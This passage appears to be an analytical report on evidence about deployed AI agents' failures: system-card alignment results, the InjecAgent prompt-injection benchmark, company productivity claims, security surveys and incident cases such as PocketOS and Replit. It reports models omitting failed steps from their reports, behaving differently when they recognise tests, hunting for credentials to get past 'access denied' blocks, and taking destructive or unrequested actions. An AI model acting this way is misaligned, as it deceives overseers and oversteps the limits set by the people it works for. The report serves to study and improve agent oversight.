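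OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An operations agent that did this might say it had repaired a service without mentioning that one step had failed.

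### When a model recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. The worry is that a model will behave better during tests than afterwards. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so treats an unchanged score as a decline.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, however, describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored. These models respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. One possible explanation is that a model mistakes an obviously artificial barrier for a puzzle it's supposed to solve. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in live use. If that holds for Sol and Astra, the 64% and 19% are probably higher than the rates in real work, but Astra is still the safer choice.

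*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can't draw conclusions about a model's alignment from counts of flags on mundane tasks. That's a serious objection to using those counts to predict how a very capable model would behave when the stakes are high. But for a company that only wants to know whether an agent will delete the wrong virtual machine, mundane tasks are the right place to look.

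### Tests that always include an attacker

Many agent tests cover problems other than rule-breaking and destructive actions. One example is InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection, which Kumar and colleagues compared with their incident registry. InjecAgent combines 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. In each case, the text a tool returns to the agent contains an attacker's instruction. By the registry's classification, the cases cover three of its twelve technical surfaces: 434 resemble enterprise assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents.

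The registry's 92 failures with no attacker include destructive commands and agents publishing things without being told to. InjecAgent can't reproduce any of these.

A model's resistance to injection attacks may reveal little about whether it will take destructive actions by mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score in OpenAI's test of known injection attacks through connected services, and 0.91 in a harder version, yet it cleaned up the wrong three machines with no attacker involved.

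InjecAgent was designed to measure prompt injection, so this isn't a defect, and support desks still need such a test. Tests should also repeat each attack, for the same reason that pass^k uses repeated trials. On a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Kumar and colleagues audited only InjecAgent, and they warn against using the number of records in their registry to decide which tests to prioritize.

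To cover failures that involve no attacker, they recommend varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. Drawing on the public cases, a tester could put test and live data on the same disk, leave a token with broad permissions in an unrelated file, and ask the agent to fix a login error. The tester could give a support agent a cancellation tool that does more than the customer wants. The tester could also give an ad agent yesterday's sales figures before they include late purchases, and check whether it cuts the better campaign.

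The company should run each scenario many times with the prompt, tools and credentials that the agent will have in live use. OpenAI's results changed a lot when it added a confirmation policy, so a score for the model alone may differ greatly from what a particular company would get.

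## What companies and surveys report

Companies that run agents can see how the agents behave with real tools and real customers, which laboratory tests can only approximate. A few publish figures, but they choose which ones, and most either sell the agent they describe or want to convince investors of its value. Surveys can reach companies that publish nothing, but vendors of security products often fund these surveys.

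### Network repairs at Microsoft

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, June 2026) is one of the more detailed accounts of agents repairing live systems. It describes four agents that fix faults in network equipment such as routers and firewalls. The paper identifies the operator only as "a major cloud provider", but Arun Malik is an engineer in the networking group at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

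Suppose a router starts dropping traffic. The repair then goes through these steps:

1. The intake agent classifies the fault, adds information about the surrounding network and past faults, and decides whether the system can handle it.
2. The planning agent picks the most likely cause and a repair from a library of playbooks. Its plan states what counts as success and when to abort.
3. Safety checks estimate the "blast radius", meaning which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong, and whether other equipment could carry the traffic. If the risk is above a set limit, the system blocks the repair and escalates to an engineer.
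4. The execution agent locks the router and applies the repair one step at a time. The system keeps a copy of the old settings.
5. The verification agent runs health checks and keeps watching for a set period. If the checks fail or the router gets worse, the system restores the old settings without asking anyone.

To build each playbook, the system records how engineers resolve faults, looks for patterns across similar cases, and tests the resulting procedure against past data before an agent uses it.

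This kind of rollback is safer than most because the agent undoes its own recent change on a single device, and a router's settings don't contain customers' bookings. Its benefit is also limited. Restoring the old settings brings back the original fault, which an engineer still has to fix.

The agents' authority varies by type of fault. At the lowest of five levels they only advise, and at the highest they can also revise their own procedures. To move up a level, they need a sustained good record on several measures, including how often they succeed, act needlessly, trigger a rollback or get overruled by an engineer. Demotion is automatic. If too many repairs of one type fail within a set period, the agents lose authority over that type, and if failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

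Malik doesn't give the thresholds, but a rule based on failure rates works best against frequent, small mistakes. If a single bad repair cuts off a data centre, demotion comes too late, so protection against that kind of failure depends on the blast-radius check.

### What the Microsoft results leave out

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They make a needless fix in less than 5% of cases, and none of those fixes visibly affected customers. Automatic rollbacks followed "a small percentage" of repair attempts, and every rollback finished within its time limit.

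The paper gives no incident counts, so nobody outside the company can check these rates. The counts matter most for the claim that needless fixes never affected customers. If there were 60 such fixes, the true share that affect customers could still be as high as 1 in 20. If there were 60,000, it would be at most about 1 in 20,000.

The 90% also depends on which faults are in the calculation. Imagine a network with 1,000 faults a month:

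| Type of fault | Faults | Resolved by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 300 | 280 (93%) |
| Supported but less familiar | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Outside the system's scope | 500 | 0 |
| All faults | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |

These numbers are invented, but they fit Malik's statement that the agents resolve a majority of faults in supported categories and over 90% of well-understood ones. Engineers would still have to fix 600 of the 1,000 faults. The comparison of repair times may also overstate the agents' advantage, because the faults that agents can handle were probably quicker for engineers to fix too.

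Malik also writes that the safety framework kept all potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification". The checks in step 3 can stop a dangerous plan, but the health checks in step 5 happen after the change is live, so every rollback means an unsuccessful repair reached production for a while. The claim is more believable if it means that no bad repair caused serious harm.

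### Salesforce's faster repairs

Salesforce reports a smaller improvement, with people still making the decisions. Deborah Donoghue, the vice president in charge of the company's incident response, writes in *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* that resolution time fell by roughly 70 to 80% for the most common major incidents, which Salesforce calls Severity 2.

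Engineers woken at 3 a.m. previously had to piece together data from 10 to 15 tools. Agents now collect that data, suggest causes, run simple tests and prepare a repair that a person can start with one click.

The article's only baseline is that some of these incidents used to last more than 12 hours. A cut of 70 to 80% would shorten a 12-hour incident to between 2.4 and 3.6 hours. Donoghue doesn't give the number of incidents or the period. The article also advertises Agentforce, the Salesforce product that the system runs on.

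Malik's agents cut repair times by about 99%, but this doesn't show that they are better than Salesforce's, because a known fault in one router is much easier to resolve than a major incident in a company with thousands of services.

If Salesforce's figure is right, most of the delay came from gathering information and preparing the repair, and removing the final human approval would save very little more time. A company could then get most of the speed without letting an agent change production systems by itself. However, Salesforce also introduced machine-learning software that detects anomalies and a system that ranks which customers to help first, so the agents may account for only part of the improvement.

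### Three companies revise their support claims

In customer support, companies have made bolder claims and had to revise some of them:

| Company | Early claim | Revision | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | February 2024: the bot does the work of 700 agents | May 2025: too much focus on cost lowered quality, so Klarna hires people | Summer 2026: the bot does the work of about 850, and there was no reversal |
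| Salesforce | 2025: AI agents allowed it to cut about 4,000 support jobs | Later: "Reshaping, Not Reducing" | April 2026: the support caseload is down 8% |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | July 2025: a voice bot makes 45 jobs unnecessary | August 2025: the bank keeps the jobs and apologises | July 2026: hundreds of outsourced chat jobs reportedly gone |

The Swedish payments company Klarna used an OpenAI model for its customer support bot. OpenAI reported that the bot had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's support chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the bot as with human agents.

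In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising support and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). A week later, *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quoted him as saying that the bot still handled 1.3 million errands a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. Klarna was hiring people for more difficult conversations while also giving the bot more to do, although many headlines had described his remarks to Bloomberg as a retreat from AI.

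Siemiatkowski still denies that Klarna reversed course. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for 'top of wallet'* (2026), he says Klarna had run its human support mainly to keep costs down and now wants to pay for better human agents. Early in 2026, he described a plan to recruit them from Klarna's customers and make human help a "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive.

He is mostly right about the bot, which handled two thirds of chats both in early 2024 and in May 2025. But his explanation makes the original satisfaction figure less impressive, because if Klarna was choosing its human support based on price, a bot that matched it may not have been very good.

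The figures for replaced workers are hard to interpret too. For 700 people to handle 2.3 million conversations a month, each would have to complete nearly 3,300. By the later figures, 800 people would have completed about 1,600 errands each. An errand may take several conversations, or Klarna may have changed how it converts workload into a number of agents. Without knowing that conversion, readers can learn little from the claim that the system does "the work of 850 agents".

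In November 2025, Klarna also said the bot had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) pointed out that the company's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. But the number of active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The bot may well have saved money compared with hiring more people, but the accounts aren't enough to confirm the $60 million because they don't show what Klarna would have spent without the bot.

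**Salesforce.** In 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said that Agentforce had allowed Salesforce to cut its support workforce by almost half, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff*. Salesforce later said it had moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business and left some vacancies unfilled. If Benioff's figure of 4,000 was right, most of the reduction must have come from unfilled vacancies or people leaving, because the company moved only hundreds.

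Salesforce reported that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations, resolved 63% of them, and received satisfaction scores similar to those of human agents. On one page, the company says Agentforce reached these figures a few months after its launch, and on another, a year after.

By April 2026 the total was 3 million conversations, and the support caseload had fallen by 8% in a year, or more than 170,000 cases, according to Fortune (2026). These figures allow an unusual comparison between a resolution rate and the change in caseload. If the agent resolved 63% of the 3 million conversations, or about 1.9 million, the caseload fell by only about one case for every 11 conversations resolved.

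Salesforce gained customers during the year, which explains some of the gap. But even if the caseload would otherwise have grown by 20%, the agent would have prevented only about 600,000 cases, less than a third of the conversations it resolved. The other conversations were probably about questions that customers would have answered by reading a help page, or problems that they still had to take to a person. A company that multiplies its resolution rate by the cost of a support case will therefore greatly overestimate its savings.

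At the end of July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission.

The bank gave in and reversed the layoffs the following month. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bot may really have taken 2,000 calls a week, but if other calls rose by 3,000 a week, the bank would still have needed more staff. The mistake may therefore have been in the forecast rather than the bot.

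The reversal didn't last, at least for text chats. By May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. In July, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of chat workers at Nutun, a South African contractor, had lost their roles. The 45 restored jobs alone therefore don't show that AI support failed at the bank.

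### How a lost customer becomes a resolved ticket

The Commonwealth Bank figure counts conversations that needed no employee, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. A chat can count as resolved because the customer gave up, as with the wrongly closed tickets described earlier.

With 1,000 invented chats, the rates might look like this:

| What happened | Chats | Resolved, if no employee joined | Resolved, if the customer also didn't return to the chat within a week |
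|---|---|---|---|
| The bot solved the problem | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| The customer gave up | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| The customer phoned instead | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The customer started another chat | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| An employee took over | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution rate | | 90% | 85% |

The customer support bot solved the problem in only 65% of chats. Checking for repeat chats does little to reveal the unsolved cases, because it misses customers who gave up or phoned instead.

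The bank could raise the first rate by making its service worse. If it hid the option to ask for a person, and half of the 100 customers who now reach an employee gave up, the rate would rise to 95%. The bot would solve no more problems than before, and 50 more customers would be left with an unsolved problem.

Klarna reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries after introducing its chatbot and took this as a sign of more accurate answers. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* notes that part of the decline could come from people who didn't want to deal with a chatbot.

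Satisfaction scores can also mislead, because bots and employees often handle different questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that bots get the simple questions and people get the more nuanced ones. A bot that confirms payments should score higher than an employee who handles disputed debts. If their scores are equal, the bot may be doing worse than a person would with the same questions, as the agent in Alibaba's randomised trial did.

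### A 40% improvement in advertising

Jen Scheel, an executive at the large advertising group dentsu, described a pilot in which an agent built into an ad-buying platform set up and worked on live campaigns. Scheel said the cost per booking improved by about 40%. The remarks came from a panel that the ad exchange Index Exchange hosted and wrote up in November 2026.

Brinsa found that the published account doesn't give the client, platform, market, dates, number of campaigns or basis for comparison. The account also quotes Scheel as saying that the team could work 40% faster, but it doesn't explain how the two figures relate. The difference matters to a client because faster work saves the agency time, while a lower cost per booking saves the client money.

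Taken literally, the claim means 67% more bookings for the same budget. If a booking used to cost $50 in ads and now costs $30, $10,000 buys 333 bookings instead of 200. In the live test of HOBA, the Kuaishou system described earlier, conversion value per dollar rose by about 3%. A gain 20 times as large needs strong evidence, even though a badly run campaign may leave much more room for improvement than Kuaishou's software did.

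The improvement could also be luck. With a budget of $500, the same improvement would mean 17 bookings instead of 10. If the agent made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance in about one comparison in eight. An agency that ran eight small pilots and reported only the best one could easily get such a result. Nothing suggests that dentsu did this, but the published details don't rule it out.

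Seasonal demand is another possible explanation. If dentsu compared the pilot with an earlier period and the client sells holidays, more people may have been ready to book during the pilot. The agent could also have shown more ads to people who were about to book anyway.

Both companies benefit from the story. Brinsa notes that dentsu works with Index Exchange on choosing which ad space to offer buyers. Index Exchange's *Innovators Unscripted* shows another dentsu executive discussing ad agents at the exchange's event in January 2026. Another member of the November panel, however, Tyler DeNicola of DirecTV Advertising, said the field was still too new for clear results.

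The pilot therefore shows that a large agency has tried an agent on live campaigns, but not that the client got more for its money. To show that, dentsu would have to run similar campaigns with and without the agent over the same weeks. Brinsa adds that a claim about faster work should account for the time people spend checking and correcting the agent, as well as the cost of running it.

### Two surveys of security staff

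None of these companies reports how often its agents caused harm. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that promotes good practice in cloud security, has asked companies about this in two surveys:

| | Survey with Token Security | Survey with Zenity |
|---|---|---|
| When | January 2026 | September and November 2025 |
| Responses | 418 | 445 |
| Had an incident in the past year | 65% | 47% |
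| Other main finding | 82% found previously unknown agents | 53% had agents exceed their intended permissions |

IT and security professionals answered both surveys online. Each sponsor paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance analysed the answers. Token Security and Zenity both sell products for controlling AI agents. Token Security (2026) uses the results to tell potential customers that they have less control over their agents than they think.

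The wording of the questions matters a lot. The Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) announcement of the first survey refers to "AI agent-related incidents" without defining them. Its announcement of the Zenity survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), refers to "a security incident involving an AI agent", which sounds narrower. A support agent that promised the wrong refund might count in the first survey but not the second. Respondents could also have counted attacks on agents.

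The difference between 47% and 65% is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that incidents became more common over the winter. Different questions and different respondents could explain all of it.

The first survey also asked about consequences. According to The Paypers, the percentages refer only to organisations that had an incident. The third column converts them to shares of all respondents:

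| Consequence | Of those with an incident | Of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 61% | 40% |
| Operational disruption | 43% | 28% |
| Unintended actions in business processes | 41% | 27% |
| Financial losses | 35% | 23% |
| Delays in services | 31% | 20% |

The rows for unintended actions and delays come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The announcement gives no amounts for financial losses, so a loss could be $50 or $5 million.

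Respondents said every incident they reported had a material effect on the business. That's odd, because security teams often catch problems before they do any damage. Perhaps they didn't count near misses as incidents, or the list of answers made it hard to choose "no effect".

Most of the organisations that had incidents don't describe their agents as fully autonomous. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report on the first survey, puts the share of organisations with fully autonomous agents at 13%. Even if every one of them had an incident, other organisations would account for 52 of the 65 percentage points.

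In the first survey, 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year. The headline about the survey overstates this result by saying that 82% "have" unknown agents. The enterprises presumably know about those agents now. Others may remain undiscovered, but the figure doesn't measure them.

Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said that agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organisations. Only 53% of survey respondents reported that this had happened. Kliger seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who said it never happens, including anyone who wasn't sure. Many probably weren't sure, because only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

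### How common incidents and few public cases can both be true

In the first survey, 65% of the 418 respondents, or about 270, reported incidents at their organisations. That is nearly as many as the verified cases in Cyera's entire public count. The survey probably overstates how common incidents are, and the public record probably misses many of them.

The respondents weren't a random sample of companies. Someone whose agent has leaked a customer list is more likely to spend 15 minutes on a survey about agent security than someone whose agents have caused no trouble. If people who had experienced an incident were three times as likely to respond, a true share of 38% would produce the reported 65%. The usual margin of error, about five points for a survey of this size, doesn't account for this bias.

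Most incidents that companies can keep private don't appear in the public record. An anonymous survey can reveal some of them, such as an agent copying salary data into a folder that the whole company can open.

Surveys can find that many companies have incidents even when registries list few cases. Suppose 20,000 companies use agents much as the surveyed companies do, and 38% of them, or 7,600, have an incident in a year. If one in 40 of these incidents became public, registries would gain 190 cases. Both the number of companies and the share of incidents that becomes public are guesses.

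The surveys don't give a failure rate either, because a company with one incident in ten million tasks and a company with one every week both answer "yes". A bank whose agents handle two million conversations a month could have an incident every year even if the agents were far more reliable than its staff. Larger companies may therefore be more likely to report an incident simply because their agents do more work.

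## What oversight was in place when agents failed

Surveys can show that many companies had incidents, but not what might have stopped them. Case reports give more detail on that, and the table below compares seven of them by what the agent's credential could reach, whether approval was enforced by a system or only requested in written instructions, whether anyone could undo the action, who noticed the problem, and how soon. "Unknown" means that the public accounts don't include the information.

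| Case | What the agent could reach | Approval | Could anyone undo it? | Who noticed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database, during development work | Requested only, as a written freeze | Yes, by rollback | The user | Unknown |
| PocketOS | The whole hosting account | Requested only, in written rules | Not through the API, but the host recovered the data in about three days | The founder | Within 10 minutes |
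| AWS Cost Explorer | Everything in the engineer's role, which was broader than intended | Second person's approval not enforced; Kiro's own approval setting unknown | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours | Unknown | Unknown |
| Personal website, July 2026 | The live database | None | Mostly, from backups and other sources | The agent, which reported it | Apparently at once |
| Delta Concierge | The passenger's whole booking | No confirmation step | Staff reportedly said no | The passenger | Unknown |
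| Cursor's support bot | Emails to customers | Unknown | Partly, by a public correction | Cursor's staff | About three hours after a user posted the email |
| Accounting agent | Paid API calls | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though the loop ran for under an hour |

We don't know of anyone approving the harmful action in any of the seven cases. The cases therefore show what can happen without enforced approval, but we can't use them to judge how well enforced approval works. They also make written instructions look less effective than they are, because news reports don't cover agents that obey an instruction such as a freeze. In OpenAI's laboratory test, a written confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths.

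No account credits an automated alarm with finding the problem, though two of the seven don't say what did.

Noticing a failure quickly helps only if the damage is still growing or someone can reverse it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but the deletion was long over by then. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 over most of an hour, so stopping it after 10 minutes might have kept the bill under $10,000.

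Railway's off-site copies later saved PocketOS's data. At first, though, the delete command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, according to Abdelwahab.

### 695 incidents and 12 kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University conducted the largest study of how people lose control of agents. They searched all 3,754 records in two incident registries, AIID and AIAAIC, for product names, tags and title words, and found 979 candidates, 29 of them duplicates. They then read the linked reports for the remaining 950 and rejected 255: 135 didn't involve an agent, 52 involved no failure or harm, and 68 didn't concern how the agent and people interacted. That left 695 incidents.

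Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in a random 200 of these incidents and grouped the descriptions into types. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 types, which they call failure modes. They also labelled each incident by autonomy. Low autonomy means a person took part in every step. High autonomy means the agent led the work while the person delegated it, approved proposals or watched.

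The table gives the number of incidents for each mode and, in brackets, the share of all incidents at that level. One incident can involve several modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | |
| People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| People can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
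| People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| People can't easily pause or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The agent goes beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| *When something goes wrong* | | |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People see the error but have no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
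| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| *Over time* | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Old permissions extend to new tasks | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| People become dependent on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 failure modes occur at both levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that more autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than it creates a new kind. For example, the image generator Playground AI and OpenAI's Operator both went beyond the user's request. Playground AI lightened the skin of a student who wanted a more professional photo, and Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones.

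The labelling seems fairly reliable. Two researchers separately labelled 139 incidents, and their agreement on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The percentages are less useful because they describe only the incidents that reached the two registries, and the researchers draw no conclusions from them. Still, it makes sense that people ran out of time mostly at high autonomy, because an agent's deletion has already happened by the time anyone sees it, while a chatbot's false answer usually has no effect until somebody acts on it.

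### What the settings decide

Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. If Operator had been able to search shops but not pay, the same model with the same misunderstanding would have returned a list of eggs instead of buying them.

A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos was gone. An Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians to sites by mistake while staff tried to stop it. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. While exploring a gym's booking system, another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place.

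The argument is convincing for individual cases, but the study doesn't test it. Testing it would mean giving the same model the same task under different settings, and the researchers recommend that others do this.

They also argue that approval steps can fail in four ways: the agent skips the step, the one dangerous operation doesn't require approval, the agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked, or the approver stops reading. Their evidence is uneven. For the missing step, they cite a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The export didn't require approval. For inherited authority, they rely on the Kiro incident and treat as settled some details that come only from the Financial Times's unnamed sources. For approvers who stop reading, they cite earlier research on people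 who check automated recommendations.

The finding about low autonomy is also weaker than it sounds, because the study defines agents broadly enough to include ChatGPT, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. It counts an Alexa playing loud music at 2 a.m. as a failure at low autonomy, but that incident is little help to a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised. The study also doesn't measure how much harm each incident did, so its results are consistent with failures being fewer or milder at low autonomy.

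Most importantly, the study can't compare agents that need approval with agents that don't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its high-autonomy group includes both agents whose plans the user approves and agents whose users see only a summary afterwards. They also note that the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from comparing older products with newer ones. The study gives good reasons not to rely on approval alone, but it doesn't show that approval fails often.

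### Ordinary access errors or a new risk?

Amazon said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the Cost Explorer outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The rival explanation is that agents add their own risk because they improvise when blocked.

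Several facts support Amazon's view. The PocketOS token had the broadest of Railway's four access levels, and Railway's API treated the agent's request just as it would have treated one from an ordinary deployment script. Replit's platform let development work reach live data. On the July website, the agent put the wrong database's address in a command, a mistake a tired programmer could easily make. The Australian bot's mistaken dispatches date from 2018, well before companies had language-model agents.

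The remedies also look familiar, with Amazon requiring peer review for production access and Railway adding a delay before deletions take effect. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon to blame user error when it added such safeguards only after the outage. But the peer review requirement doesn't show whether the user or the agent was at fault, since a second person could catch a bad decision by either.

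Gizmodo replied to Amazon that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made this one. That's a fair point about who caused this outage, but it doesn't show that agents make such errors more often than engineers with the same permissions. Nobody has published that comparison.

The PocketOS incident is better evidence for the second explanation. The agent chose a deletion that nobody had requested and searched for a token that would allow it, whereas a deployment script runs only the commands written into it, with the token it was given. Even Abdelwahab, who had an interest in defending Railway, says the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step toward fixing something else, which is a mistake a script wouldn't make. The token had been a weakness since Crane's team created it, but it did no damage until the agent found it.

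OpenAI's tests provide stronger evidence because they compared models in the same situations. After a warning such as "access denied", Sol looked for a way around it more than three times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Both had the same permissions, so the difference must come from the models.

For PocketOS, the permissions were wrong and the agent also chose badly. These explanations are compatible because an agent does damage only when it attempts something harmful and the system allows it. As an invented example, suppose an agent tries a destructive workaround in one task out of 1,000, and finds a credential that permits it in one out of five of those. It then does damage once in 5,000 tasks. A model that tries half as often would halve the damage, and so would removing half of the stray credentials.

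The access explanation fits Delta's case poorly, because the passenger was entitled to cancel her own ticket and the permissions were fine. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) notes that Delta had promised Concierge would pass customers to its reservations staff when they needed more help. Instead, the agent apparently used a tool that cancelled too much. This was a mild form of improvising, although human staff make the same mistake. The accounting loop fits an older pattern, since a badly written script can also repeat a failed operation thousands of times.

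Which explanation is right affects how much access a company should give an agent. Engineers often have broad permissions because their employers trust them to leave most of those permissions unused. If Amazon is right, a role that is safe for an engineer is also safe for an agent, but if agents also improvise, the agent needs a narrower role. The evidence from PocketOS and from OpenAI's tests is strong enough to justify the narrower role, which has little downside.

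### Would tighter access have been enough?

A narrower credential would probably have prevented the damage in four of the seven cases in the first table (Replit, PocketOS, Cost Explorer and the July website). It wouldn't have helped with Delta's cancellation or the policy that Cursor's bot invented, and the accounting agent needed a limit on how often it could call the API. These cases happened to become public, so four out of seven isn't an estimate of how often access controls would work.

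Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use a larger collection to try to answer the question. They argue that companies need controls at four levels: the single agent, groups of agents that share data, the people who supervise them, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. Controls on the single agent include limited access, spending limits, filters and automatic shutdown.

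Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 incidents from 2023 to July 2026. A language model extracted the details from each report, and fixed rules then assigned each incident one main level and any others that contributed. The main level was the single agent in 52 incidents (84%), groups of agents in seven, human supervision in two and operations in one. But 51 of the 62 (82%) also involved at least one other level, which they take as evidence that controls on the single agent aren't enough.

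The study assigns an incident to the single-agent level if a well-designed control at that level would have prevented it. By that rule, such controls would have prevented 52 of the 62 incidents. Problems coded at other levels show what else was wrong at the time, but they don't show that a control on the agent would have been inadequate. If agent-level controls sometimes fail, that is a good reason to have controls at other levels too, but the study has no data on how often they fail.

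The codes for contributing levels are also the least reliable part of the study. When Telukunta and colleagues repeated the coding with a model from another company, agreement on the main level was reasonable, at 0.64 on the scale described above. For the contributing levels, the average overlap was only 17%, which means that both models assigned about one in six of the levels that either assigned. The first author settled the disagreements alone.

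Many of the incidents involved prompt injection or other attacks, and some were researchers' demonstrations. The results may therefore be weak evidence about mistakes an agent makes without an attacker, such as cancelling the wrong flight. Access controls won't prevent everything, but Delta's case is better evidence for that than the 82% figure.

The framework is more useful on supervisors' workload. Telukunta and colleagues argue that people's capacity to check agents, multiplied by the help they get from sorting and summaries, must match what the agents produce at the busiest moment. They admit that the quantities in their formula are hard to measure, but a company can estimate a simple version in minutes. Suppose two employees approve refunds, each check takes four minutes, and 600 requests arrive on the busiest day. The employees can check 240 in eight hours. The other 360 customers must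 wait, or the employees start approving refunds without reading the requests. If the company requires approval only for refunds over $100, and 120 of the requests are above that amount, the employees can check all of those in four hours.

### Advertising: limits and logs

No named company has reported a loss caused by its ad agent, so the first table has no entry for advertising, but two companies have described their controls. At a conference in May 2026, Glenniss Richards of the drug company Bayer said the company sets spending limits for its buying agents, according to Digiday. The limits, whose amounts Richards didn't give, are meant to stop the agents from relying too heavily on established data suppliers, which would leave less room to test new ones. Richards also wants a person to oversee the agents.

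It isn't clear whether a platform enforces these limits or they appear only in the agents' instructions. Their purpose is also narrow, since an agent could stay within its limit for every data supplier and still buy ads that don't work.

The agency Rise, which has been testing buying agents for a supermarket, uses a log from the ad-technology company PubMatic. Digiday reports that the log records every change the agent made, including when and how it made it. The log also helps staff notice when an agent goes outside the limits they set. Klaudia Smykowska, a director at Rise, says she can ask why the agent made a change and reconstruct what happened.

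A log like this would settle a common dispute over whether the agent or the platform's own bidding caused an overspend. The agent's answer to "why did you make that change?" calls for more caution, because if the agent writes it only when Smykowska asks, it has the same weakness as the accounts the Replit and PocketOS agents gave of their own failures.

A log records what an agent does but doesn't stop it. If an agent starts wasting $1,000 an hour at 5 p.m. and nobody reads the log until 9 the next morning, it will have wasted $16,000. The financial company whose agent exported 45,000 records had a log, but it recorded the export only after the data had left. An alert shortens the delay, though Digiday doesn't report how quickly Rise's staff learn about drift or whether PubMatic's system can pause the agent.

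A block stops an action immediately, but only if someone thought to forbid it. Goldstuck reports that AWS sells Greenlight as a way to set rules that agents can't break. A company still has to know which rules it needs. Nobody at an agency would write a rule against moving money to the campaign with yesterday's best results, even though late sales can make that a mistake. A person who reads the log a week later might spot the mistake. Agencies therefore need blocks for large or irreversible spending and logs for decisions that require judgement.

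Some agencies cap spending on the AI itself. PMG gives each employee a daily limit on AI use, and those who keep reaching it may get a larger allowance or advice on choosing a cheaper model. Such a cap would contain a runaway loop like the accounting agent's, but it doesn't limit what an agent spends on ads.

### Failures that raise no alarm

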